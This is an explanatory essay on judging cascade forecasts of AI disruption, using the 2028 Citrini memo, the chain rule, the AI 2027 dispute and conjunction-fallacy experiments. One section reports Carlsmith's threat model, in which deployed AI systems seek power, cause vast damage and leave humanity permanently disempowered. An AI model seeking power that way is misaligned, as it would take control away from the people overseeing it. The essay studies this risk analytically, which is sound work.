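# How to assess cascade forecasts of AI disruption

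## What a cascade forecast claims: the 2028 scenario

A cascade forecast predicts an outcome that requires a series of events, called links, each of which helps to cause the next and speed it up. Many warnings about artificial intelligence take this form: software replaces some workers, their lost wages hurt other businesses, those businesses also cut jobs, and trouble in one industry becomes a general crisis. To judge how likely such an outcome is, a reader has to assess the links, the connections between them and the timetable, and the evidence on these comes from quite different sources.

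The best-known recent example is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published on 22 February 2026. Citrini developed it with Alap Shah, the chief investment officer of Lotus Technology Management. Written as a memo dated 30 June 2028, it looks back on two years in which AI layoffs reduced consumer spending, then hurt lenders, then lowered share prices. Reading it critically requires one idea from the study of industrial accidents and another from probability theory.

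### Tight coupling and conditional probability

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea of tight coupling after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two things are tightly coupled when there is "no slack or buffer or give" between them, as he wrote in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* (quoted on the website Hidden Cove). According to his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, a tightly coupled system allows no delays, its steps must happen in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment and staff. A failure therefore spreads to the next part before anyone can contain it. Perrow's example is a dam, where nothing isolates a failed part, so other parts fail too. In a loosely coupled system, such as a university, people can delay steps, change their order and find substitutes that nobody planned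 for. If a teacher is absent, for example, the university finds another.

The idea gives reasons both to believe and to doubt cascade forecasts. It explains how small failures can combine into a large one. Four did so at Three Mile Island, and by Perrow's account the operators would have handled any one of them easily. But Perrow also thought catastrophes were rare, because everything has to come together in just the right way. After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 4,000 people, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same potential. None became a comparable disaster, because the other conditions, such as a wind towards crowded housing whose residents had no warning, did not coincide. Many people also feared widespread computer failures on 1 January 2000. Engineers fixed many problems beforehand, and although some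 cash machines, card systems and power plants still failed, these failures did not set off others. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

Perrow named global financial markets as a possible addition to his list of risky systems, but he also wrote that his theory suits single, hard-wired systems, which may be only loosely coupled to one another. A labour market, a credit market and a legislature hardly form a single system in that sense, so a forecaster who claims that one failure will spread through all three has to show how they are coupled. Coupling can also change. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, thought Perrow too pessimistic because designers can loosen it on purpose. Air traffic control, for instance, keeps aircraft well apart and divides the sky into sectors, which gives controllers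 time to correct mistakes.

Conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. Mathematicians write it P(B | A), "the probability of B given A", and define it as

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

Late in the text, the 2028 memo forecasts that if its mortgage scenario came true, shares would fall about as far as in the global financial crisis, 57% from peak to trough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader imagines 100 versions of 2028. The mortgage market cracks in 5 of them, and shares fall by 57% in 4 of those 5 and in 2 of the other 95. The probability of the share crash is then 80% given a mortgage crisis but 6% overall, and the probability of both together is 4%. The reader can therefore find the memo's "if" sentence convincing and still think the disaster very unlikely. Most sentences in a cascade forecast are "if" sentences like this one,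 even when they are written as plain narrative.

### The scenario and its seven links

The memo opens by describing itself as "a scenario, not a prediction". Its stated aim is to model a risk that few people had explored, and it closes by reminding readers that it is still February 2026 and that some of what it describes will certainly not happen. Five days later, Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, put the scenario's probability at "maybe 10, 15 percent" in a podcast interview, transcribed in StationLM's *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026). He said his own base case was probably much closer to that of his critics. It would therefore be unfair to treat the memo as what its writers expect. But a date and a probability are enough to make the scenario a claim that others can test, even if it isn't called a prediction.

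The scenario begins with good news, as the first layoffs widen profit margins and the S&P 500 share index comes close to 8,000 in October 2026. It then goes sector by sector without numbering the steps, but the argument has seven links.

1. AI agents can do most office work. With the coding tools of late 2025, a competent developer can rebuild the core of a commercial software product in weeks. By 2028 agents carry out research projects many weeks long, and one that costs $200 a month does the work of a product manager on $180,000 a year.

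2. Firms adopt the agents fast and cut staff. The companies under most threat go first, because they cannot afford to hold back. ServiceNow sells workflow software by the seat, so it loses licences whenever its customers lay people off; in October 2026 it cuts 15% of its own workforce and puts the savings into AI. A company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million.

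3. Displaced workers find no comparable pay. Earlier technologies created new jobs that needed people, whereas here AI also gets better at the jobs to which people would move. A product manager who loses her post at Salesforce ends up driving for Uber on $45,000. Hundreds of thousands of others do much the same, and wages in service work fall too.

4. Total spending falls, despite cheaper goods and higher profits. White-collar workers hold half of all jobs in the memo and account for about three-quarters of discretionary spending, so that a 2% drop in their employment takes 3% to 4% off that spending. The gains go to the owners of computing power. The authors call the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts and never circulates. Shopping agents bargain away commissions, card fees and delivery charges, which ought to leave consumers with more to spend, but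 the memo dwells on the revenue that other firms lose. By the second quarter of 2027 the United States is in recession.

5. Firms answer weak sales with more automation. Companies that sell to consumers buy more AI to protect their margins, AI improves again, and the next layoffs follow. This closes the loop. Weak demand does not slow the purchases, the authors argue, because AI takes the place of payroll: a firm's AI budget can grow while its total costs shrink.

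6. Losses spread through private credit and life insurers towards mortgages. Private credit is lending by investment funds instead of banks, and much of it paid for buyouts of software companies. In September 2027 lenders mark down a $5 billion loan to Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, to 58 cents on the dollar. The fund managers own life insurers, whose customers' annuities financed such loans. Regulators tighten the insurers' capital rules, and in November 2027 markets crash. The $13 trillion mortgage market comes last. By June 2028 home prices in San Francisco have dropped 11% in a year and more borrowers are falling behind, though the authors write that this is "not yet" a full-blown mortgage crisis.

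7. Government acts too late. Federal receipts run 12% below projections in early 2028, just when more households need help. Washington argues over direct payments to displaced workers and a tax on AI computing, and has settled on nothing. Lower interest rates can ease the financial trouble but cannot make office workers scarce again.

On the day of the memo, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 high. Labour's share of GDP, the part of national income that goes to workers, has dropped from 56% in 2024 to 46%.

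The claim that the loop has "no natural brake" makes the scenario more than a list of misfortunes. According to the scenario, an ordinary recession corrects itself: builders put up too much, construction slows, interest rates fall, and building starts again. But a recession does not reverse improvements in AI, so in this account nothing reverses the downturn. The scenario calls this a "negative feedback loop", meaning a harmful one, though engineers use that term for the opposite, a loop that damps itself. Economists and the trading firm Citadel Securities rejected the mechanism within days. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covers the firm's rebuttal.

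Links 1 to 5 of the seven form the loop. Link 6 feeds back into it, since lenders who have lost money lend less and households whose wealth has shrunk spend less. Link 7 is the absence of a successful rescue, which forecasters can influence by publishing. Within two days of the memo's release, Shah was on television calling for a tax on windfall gains from AI to cushion job losses, according to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026). If enough legislators took that advice, publishing the scenario would have made it less likely.

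### How markets reacted in February 2026

The social media post that launched the memo drew 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*. On the Monday after publication, the S&P 500 fell 1%, the Nasdaq 1.1% and the Dow 1.7%. The Associated Press report for that day, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), did not mention Citrini. It attributed the fall to President Trump's decision to raise a new global tariff to 15% and to a general sell-off of companies that AI might undercut. Several headlines, however, came close to attributing the whole fall to the memo.

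Individual share prices are better evidence that the memo had an effect, but the evidence is mixed. American Express and Mastercard, which the memo singles out as victims of shopping agents that avoid card fees, lost 7% and 6%, according to the technology news site DIGIT, and Uber lost more than 4%. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) also listed the steeper falls of CrowdStrike and IBM among the memo's effects, but Choe linked CrowdStrike's 9.8% drop to a new tool from the AI company Anthropic that scans code for security flaws, and DIGIT also attributed IBM's 13% drop to Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested only that "a self-published work of fiction" had perhaps helped to bring down share prices for the first time.

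The sell-off is weak evidence for the scenario itself. Investors had been dumping software shares since the start of the year, and the memo gave them a story that fit what they were already doing. In his newsletter essay *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the sell-off to the panic among listeners to a 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion.

### Three claims that need separate tests

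Accepting the 2028 scenario means accepting that every link occurs, that each link speeds up the next, and that the whole chain finishes by the middle of 2028. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

Proof that agents can do most office work would support the claim that link 1 will occur, but it would not settle link 3 because it does not show where displaced workers go. The later links need to be tested as conditional probabilities. Strong consumer spending today is weak evidence against link 4, because link 4 is about spending after mass layoffs and pay cuts. A better test would look at what happened to spending in places where many well-paid people lost their jobs at once.

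Whether the scenario is tightly coupled depends on how quickly each step leads to the next, and the memo includes a good deal of slack. Companies set their software budgets once a year, so procurement teams first act on the new tools at the mid-year review of 2026. Well-paid workers live on savings for two or three quarters before they cut back. Investors in private credit funds have committed their money for seven to ten years and cannot withdraw it early. Each of these is a buffer in Perrow's sense, and the scenario requires all of them to fail. The memo explains how the last one fails, through the insurers and their regulators. Yet van Geelen told his interviewers that he and his colleagues are not really private credit analysts, and that in his base case the contagion stays small. Every step in the chain could also occur without the process accelerating. If layoffs reduced spending once,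 and firms then automated no faster than they would have anyway, AI would have caused a recession but not a spiral.

The date is the easiest claim to check, and several of the memo's statements about 2026 can already be tested. It is also the claim its author believes least. Van Geelen thinks the real time frame is 5 to 15 years, compared with about three in the memo, and he said that a change spread over 20 or 30 years would be fine. A slower timetable would make the crisis less likely as well as later, because workers would have time to retrain and legislators would have time to act, which lowers the probability of links 3 and 7. Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* similarly called the forecast too pessimistic in some respects, on the grounds that inertia would slow adoption outside a few sectors such as software.

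A bet on the scenario shows what happens when a test runs the three claims together. Kalshi, a prediction market where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event occurs, opened one within days. Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* gives the rules. The contract pays if official releases before July 2028 meet at least three of five conditions:

- unemployment above 10%;
- the S&P 500 down more than 30% from its level when the contract opened;
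- home prices down more than 10% in a year in any of six large cities;
- labour's share of national income below 50%;
- consumer prices lower than a year earlier.

The memo's ending would pass, but by a smaller margin than one might expect. Unemployment, San Francisco home prices and labour's share all qualify, but the stock market does not, because a 38% fall from a peak near 8,000 leaves the index only about 27% below its close on 23 February 2026.

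None of the five conditions mentions AI, and one of van Geelen's interviewers remarked on air that most of the list describes a financial crash. A debt crisis or a war could make the contract pay out even if AI replaced no office workers, and the contract would be worthless if a real displacement spiral peaked in 2031. At the time of the interview, traders put the chance at 11.6%, which was within van Geelen's own range. Kalshi reported that the price rose above 30% during March, with more than $14 million traded. Traders may have become more convinced of the seven links or only more afraid of an ordinary crash, and the price alone doesn't show which.

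## Probability theory: multiplying links, shared causes and deadlines

Kalshi's traders priced the scenario at 11.6%, which is compatible with very different beliefs about its seven links. A reader can use probability theory to estimate the probability of the outcome from estimates of the links, or to work backwards from the probability someone gives the outcome to what that person must believe about the links.

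### The chain rule

The definition of conditional probability, rearranged, gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Repeating the step for each further event gives the chain rule. For links L1 to L7,

P(all seven) = P(L1) × P(L2 | L1) × P(L3 | L1, L2) × … × P(L7 | L1, …, L6).

Each factor after the first is the probability of a link given that all the earlier links have happened. This rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any events.

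If each of the seven factors is 0.9, the whole chain has a probability of 48%. At 0.8 it has 21%, and at 0.7 it has 8%. Someone who calls each link "likely" could mean 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7, and the highest result is almost six times the lowest. Multiplying is still useful, because people tend to find a detailed story more probable than its parts allow.

If the scenario needs all seven links, van Geelen's "maybe 10, 15 percent" implies an average probability of 72% to 76% per link. (The average here is the geometric mean, the number whose seventh power is 10% or 15%.) These are high probabilities for someone who did not expect the crisis. Either he finds every link fairly likely once the earlier ones have happened, or he reached his figure some other way.

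### Shared causes

Multiplying the probabilities of the individual links gives the probability of the whole cascade only if the links are independent, meaning that learning about one doesn't change how likely the others are. The links in the 2028 scenario clearly aren't independent, because how well AI replaces office work affects whether agents can do the job, whether firms cut staff, whether displaced workers find comparable jobs, and whether more automation is a sensible response to weak sales.

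A small model shows the size of the error. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is an excellent substitute for office workers, in which case every link has a probability of 0.9. There is an 80% chance that it is a mediocre one, and then every link has a probability of 0.5. The chain's probability is

0.2 × 0.9⁷ + 0.8 × 0.5⁷ = 0.0957 + 0.0063 = 10.2%.

Each link has an average probability of 0.58 across the two worlds. Multiplying the seven averages together gives 2.2%, which is less than a quarter of the right answer.

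The difference arises because each success is evidence that we are in the world with excellent AI. Once link 1 has happened, the probability of being in that world rises from 20% to 31%, which makes link 2 more likely too. The seven conditional probabilities are 58%, 62%, 68%, 74%, 79%, 83% and 86%, and their product is 10.2%. A forecaster who gives link 7 a probability of 58% has left out the evidence from the six links that have happened by then.

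The model can also help identify which questions are most worth researching. AI is an excellent substitute in 94% of the cases where the whole chain occurs, so raising the probability of that world from 20% to 40% almost doubles the chain's probability, from 10.2% to 19.6%. If an insurance expert instead proved that link 6 has a probability of 0.9 even in the world where AI is a mediocre substitute, the chain's probability would rise only to 10.7%, because other links would probably still fail in that world.

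A shared cause can also make one link more likely and another less likely. Better AI makes layoffs more likely, but it also makes goods and services cheaper, which supports spending and makes link 4 less likely. Mass layoffs would alarm legislators, which makes link 7 less likely. A reader might reasonably think that Congress has an 80% chance of acting too late on a slow and disputed problem, but only a 50% chance with unemployment at 8% and an election coming. Treating links as independent can therefore make an estimate too high or too low, and the reader has to work out the direction of the error for each pair.

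### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used the chain rule to estimate the probability that humanity would permanently lose control to AI systems by 2070. He was then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He split the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

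1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
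5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth: 95%.

Carlsmith's premises multiply to 5.1%. The fourth is a good example of conditioning. He thought the damage was much more likely if premises 2 and 3 were true, since people would then be building dangerous systems that were tempting to use. He gave the premise only 65%, partly because he expected smaller accidents to come first, so it also requires people to respond badly to those warnings. Rising unemployment would similarly give legislators a warning and a chance to respond.

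Carlsmith called his numbers unstable, and his own checks support this. When he put low and high estimates into the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he roughly doubled the total, to more than 10%. Small changes to the premises can produce a doubling. Raising each of the first five by a seventh of its value, so that 65% becomes 74% and 40% becomes 46%, brings the product to 10%.

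He also tested whether the number of premises affected the answer. A version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, again came to about 5%, and versions that listed the ways humanity might escape gave about a 95% chance of escape. But he admitted that he had got used to thinking in the original six steps, so the agreement is less reassuring.

### The multiple stage fallacy and its critics

Carlsmith knew the standard objection to his method, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. Yudkowsky's example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a probability of 50%, and put Trump's overall chance at 2%. By the following March, Trump had survived four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would survive the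 other two, while prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination.

Yudkowsky blames three habits. Forecasters estimate a late stage as things look today, when they should imagine a world that has already surprised them several times. They treat every stage as compulsory, although there may be another way to the same outcome. And they avoid numbers near 0 or 100%, which lets anyone make an event look improbable by adding stages. For example, if an event with a true probability of 90% is split into seven stages, each stage needs an average of 98.5%. A cautious reader who never goes above 90% will arrive at 48% at most.

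One famous miss, which Yudkowsky picked after the surprise, does not prove that multiplying stages generally produces estimates that are too low. He concedes that a low figure in August 2015 might not have been crazy. The gap between 25% and 74% is stronger evidence because it concerns what Silver's stages implied after four successes, which is where a failure to condition would show.

Yudkowsky's harsher example was a blog post in which the programmer Jeff Kaufman multiplied the probabilities of many stages to estimate the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had conditioned every stage on the earlier ones and had said so in a footnote. He had also looked for other routes to revival and found none likely enough to matter. But he accepted that it is very hard to imagine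 several surprises and fully account for what one would learn from them, and that the 75% his first attempt gave to failure for "other" reasons was too high.

Kaufman's best evidence for the method is the conversion funnel. To predict what share of its website's visitors will buy something, a company estimates the share that gets through each step and multiplies these together. He reports that this works much better than guessing the overall share. But the company can measure each conditional probability directly, for example by counting how many of the people who reached the payment page went on to pay. Cascade forecasters have no comparable data, because nobody has a sample of economies that have reached link 5.

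The chain rule still gives the right answer when an outcome requires every stage and the forecaster conditions each stage's probability on the earlier ones. Carlsmith pointed out that a forecaster who instead estimates the conclusion directly, or reduces the argument to one or two premises, may hide how many things have to happen.

The harder objection is that a catastrophe may not require every condition in the chain. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argued in 2022 that many separate failures could each lead to an AI catastrophe. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares his view with Carlsmith's. In a conjunctive model, the disaster needs all its conditions, so it can't be more likely than the least likely of them. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so the disaster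 is at least as likely as the most likely condition. Real disasters usually mix the two. For example, a disaster could result either from C1 and C2 together or from C3 alone. Carlsmith accepted a mild form of the objection. He treated his 5% as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that did not fit his premises.

Treating routes to disaster as independent when they share a cause can overstate the chance that at least one of them leads there. Seven independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 52% chance of disaster. Suppose instead that each route has an independent 50% chance in the same one of five equally likely scenarios, and no chance in the other four. Each still averages 10%, but the chance of disaster is just under 20%, because all the routes depend on the same scenario. A shared cause has the opposite effect on a chain, making it more likely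 that every link holds than multiplying the links' average probabilities suggests.

### Which links the 2028 scenario requires

Whether a link is required depends on the outcome being forecast. All seven are required for the story as Citrini and Shah told it, but few readers care whether events follow the memo exactly. A more useful outcome to forecast is a severe recession, with unemployment above 10%, caused mainly by AI layoffs. Some links are essential to that outcome, and others have substitutes.

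| Link | Does that outcome require it? | What could take its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents can do most office work | In a weaker form | Agents that can do enough of it to replace many workers, or executives who cut jobs because they expect such agents soon |
| 2. Firms adopt agents fast and cut staff | Yes | Hiring freezes, which work more slowly |
| 3. Displaced workers find no comparable pay | Largely | Fear, if people who still have jobs start to save more |
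| 4. Total spending falls | Yes | Nothing |
| 5. Firms answer weak sales with more automation | Only for a spiral | A first round of layoffs that is large enough by itself |
| 6. Losses spread through private credit and insurers to mortgages | No | Banks, bond markets or falling share prices |
| 7. Government acts too late | Yes | Help that comes in time but is too small or goes to the wrong people |

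The memo's ending supports the entry for link 6, since unemployment passes 10% before the mortgage crisis is full-blown. With every conditional probability at 0.8, the seven-link story has a 21% chance. Removing links 5 and 6 raises it to 33%, and a reader who requires a spiral has to put link 5 back, which gives 26%. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, and they show how much the answer depends on which links people include, a choice they often make without noticing.

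A looser definition of the outcome, like the one in Kalshi's contract, also counts recessions that AI layoffs did not cause. For example, if AI investment collapsed because the tools disappointed, the resulting recession would count even though link 1 was false.

Link 7 works the other way, because it combines several requirements. *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a newsletter reply to the memo, objects that the scenario needs change at 10 to 12 times the pace of any precedent while every force that could offset it fails at the same time. Besides government aid, those forces could include cheaper goods, lower interest rates and new kinds of work. If four such forces each had an independent 70% chance of failing, all four would fail only 24% of the time. The defence is again a shared cause, since AI good enough to do most office work might also do most of the new work. That seems plausible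 for new jobs but much less so for interest rates or emergency payments, whose success doesn't depend on how well AI does office work. A defender of the scenario needs a separate argument for each of those.

### Deadlines

The chain rule does not account for time, but the scenario has a deadline of 30 June 2028, 28 months after its publication. If the five links of the loop must happen one after another, and all are certain to happen eventually, the only uncertainty about them is whether they will all happen by that date. Link 6 is left out because it can run alongside them, and link 7 because it is the absence of an event.

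The simplest model of a random wait is the exponential distribution, in which the chance that something happens next month stays the same however long people have already waited. For five such waits in a row, each with an average of m months, the probability that all five end within t months is

1 − e⁻ˣ (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24), where x = t/m.

If each link takes 6 months on average, x is 4.67 and the chain has a 50% chance of meeting the deadline. If each takes 9 months on average, the chance drops to 20%, so a forecaster who was right about every link and causal connection but assumed 6 months per link would still have an 80% chance of being wrong about the date.

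A chain is more likely to meet the deadline if each link takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first link still averages 6 months, but each later one is 30% shorter than the one before, so that the averages are 6, 4.2, 2.9, 2.1 and 1.4 months. The chance of finishing within 28 months is then about 90%, compared with about 50% without acceleration. If each link is only 10% shorter, the chance is 67%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the assumed rate of acceleration. At 30%, even an endless series of links would take only 20 months on average (6 divided by 0.3), so a chain of any length would, on average, finish before the deadline.

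Other assumptions matter less. If the last two links run side by side instead of in sequence, the 50% probability rises to 59%. Real delays are also often less random than the exponential model assumes. Five waits of exactly 6 months take 30 months and always miss the deadline, while the five accelerating waits, if fixed, take under 17 months and always meet it. Some of the scenario's delays, such as the annual software budgets, are regular in this way. The more regular the waits, the more the forecast depends on getting their average length right.

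The calculation also shows how much a late link lowers a forecast's chance, long before the final date. The chain with 6-month waits starts with a 50% chance. If link 1 has still not happened after ten months, 18 months remain for all five links, and the chance falls to 18%.

To combine the two calculations, a reader can multiply the chance that all the links ever occur by the chance that, if they do, they occur in time. Seven links at 0.8 each and an even chance of meeting the deadline give about 10%. This would count the deadline twice if the 0.8s already meant "by mid-2028".

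### An assumed acceleration: the dispute over AI 2027

The April 2025 forecast *AI 2027* shows how much an assumed speed-up can matter. It is a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes far more capable than people within a few years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published it with a model of when companies would build a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that programs as well as the best engineers at a leading lab, but much faster and more cheaply.

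One version of the model uses time horizons, which the evaluation group METR measures. A system with an 80% time horizon of one hour completes 80% of tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The forecasters started with a horizon of 15 minutes, assumed that it would first double in 4.5 months, and asked when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland set that threshold at ten years of human work, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic set it at six weeks. They gave a 40% to 45% probability that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last.

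In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who blogs as titotal worked out what that curve implies. Ten doublings take the horizon from 15 minutes to 256 hours, roughly the six working weeks that Jurkovic wanted. They take 45 months at a constant pace, but only 29 if the doublings shrink. The total time for infinitely many shrinking doublings is the first doubling time, 4.5 months, divided by the rate of shrinkage, 0.1, which is also 45 months. The date when the horizon becomes infinite therefore depends only on those two numbers, not on the starting horizon. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although its median moved to 2035.

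Titotal conceded that a curve going to infinity may still be a fair approximation for a few years, but objected that nothing justified this particular curve. The forecasters had treated the 10% as certain instead of giving a range, and the historical record consisted of 11 data points. Titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to those points, each with three adjustable numbers, and could hardly tell them apart on past data. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves, each with some argument behind it, put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from the following year to never. Titotal endorsed none of them, so the exercise shows that the data could not settle the date, but not that the forecast date was too early.

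Lifland replied the same day, for himself and Kokotajlo, in a comment beneath titotal's post. He accepted several errors, dropped one of the arguments for the accelerating curve and paid titotal $500. But he defended the acceleration, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, because AIs would by then already have the skills to plan and correct mistakes over long periods. He added that without any built-in acceleration, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be significantly less likely, though the probability would still be above 10% if one accepted the rest of the model.

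The forecasters' dates then moved later, before moving earlier again in the spring of 2026. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario appeared and the end of 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's went from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model, and later to 2035. Neither had ever been confident of 2027, although several newspapers reported that they had. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", a system that an AI company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human programmers, from late 2029 to the middle of 2028.

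AI Futures Project's next update moves much closer to titotal's position. It acknowledges that strong disagreement about how far time horizons will accelerate can lead to "vastly different predictions", so it adds two other methods, which extrapolate the leading AI company's revenue and how much faster AI makes programmers. On Kokotajlo's median figures, AI currently doubles programmers' speed, the gain over their unaided speed doubles every five months, and an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed. Getting there takes a little over four doublings of the gain, or about 21 months. It would take 15 months if the gain doubled every three and a half months, the rate the group calculated from surveys of Anthropic's staff.

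All three methods gave similar dates, and the forecasters became somewhat more confident. They also estimated that AI progress had run at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in the middle of 2027. That is a much better result than criticism of the original curve might have suggested, and it is evidence for fast progress on link 1, at least in programming. The agreement between the methods deserves less weight because the same people chose the inputs, and all three methods feed into one model of how AI research speeds up. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Errors in the three estimates may therefore be correlated, as the outcomes of the seven links may be.

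## Experiments on judgement: why detailed chains seem likely

A forecaster can apply the chain rule correctly and still use bad probabilities. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have tested how people judge the chance that several events will all happen. They have mostly found that people overestimate it, especially when a plausible cause connects the events. But some ways of splitting an outcome into parts make people underestimate it.

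### Linda and the invasion of Poland

The best-known experiment is about an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone.

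Tversky and Kahneman attributed the mistake to resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and not like a bank teller, so adding feminism makes the statement fit her better. When they said only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost nobody made the mistake. With the full description, the mistake was hard to prevent. When offered an imaginary $10 prize for betting on the right statement, 56% of 60 students still bet on the feminist bank teller. Training in statistics helped more, but 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the mistake. Expert knowledge of the subject did not help. When 103 hospital doctors ranked a patient's likely symptoms, they made the same kind of mistake 91% of the time on average.

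In a forecast, the added detail is often a cause of the predicted event. Tversky and Kahneman tested this in July 1982 on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. Yudkowsky notes in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy* that nobody could have taken the shorter statement to mean "suspension but no invasion", because each group saw only one statement.

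The longer story got more than three times the probability, but both figures were below half a percent, and the ratio may be quite different for events with a probability near 10%. The ratio was smaller in two other comparisons. Students gave a 2.2% chance to a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1% to a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood. The forecasters gave 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the effect was weaker for oil because anyone who imagines such a fall in consumption already thinks of high prices.

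They concluded from similar problems about crimes and motives that a cause makes an event seem likelier when it explains the event well, is fairly likely itself and doesn't come to mind at once. The path through private credit and life insurers in the 2028 scenario may well have this effect, because few readers would have thought of it and it makes the crash easier to believe. But unemployment could pass 10% without that path, so adding it to the forecast can only lower the forecast's probability.

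Two questions about heart attacks show how much the causal connection matters. Of 115 students, 58% mistakenly thought that a randomly chosen Mr F. was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. Tversky and Kahneman then changed the question so that the person over 55 was an unrelated man, Mr G. Each event was as probable as before, but the share of students who made the error fell to 29%.

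### Overrated chains and underrated brakes

People also overrate chains that don't tell a story. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) had people choose between gambles on a single chance event and gambles on a series of them. They judged the probability of a series to be too close to that of its individual events, so they overestimated the chance that every event would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

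Imagine three bets on drawing marbles from a bag, with each marble put back before the next draw:

- one red marble from a bag that is half red: 50%;
- seven red marbles in a row from a bag that is 90% red: 48%;
- at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that is 10% red: 52%.

Someone who judges each bet by the probability of a single draw will prefer the seven reds in a row, the worst of the three bets, and avoid the best one.

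A cascade resembles the bet on seven reds in a row. The forces that could stop it resemble the bet on at least one red, because one might be enough even if each looks weak by itself. In two studies reported in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, Carlson and Yates found that people very often rated "A or B" as less likely than one of the two events alone, as if they were averaging the two likelihoods. A reader who makes both errors will overestimate the chance of the chain and underestimate the chance that something breaks it, and both mistakes make the crisis seem more likely than it is.

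Imagining an outcome can also make it seem likelier. Before the 1976 presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ. Also asking students to explain the outcome made no difference. Readers of the 2028 memo do something similar when they imagine looking back on the crisis from June 2028.

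Knowing the individual links well may not correct the error. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) reports an experiment in which people with more experience of the component events were better at telling likely combinations from unlikely ones, but overestimated the combinations just as much. A labour economist and a credit analyst could therefore each judge their own link well and still overestimate the probability of the whole chain.

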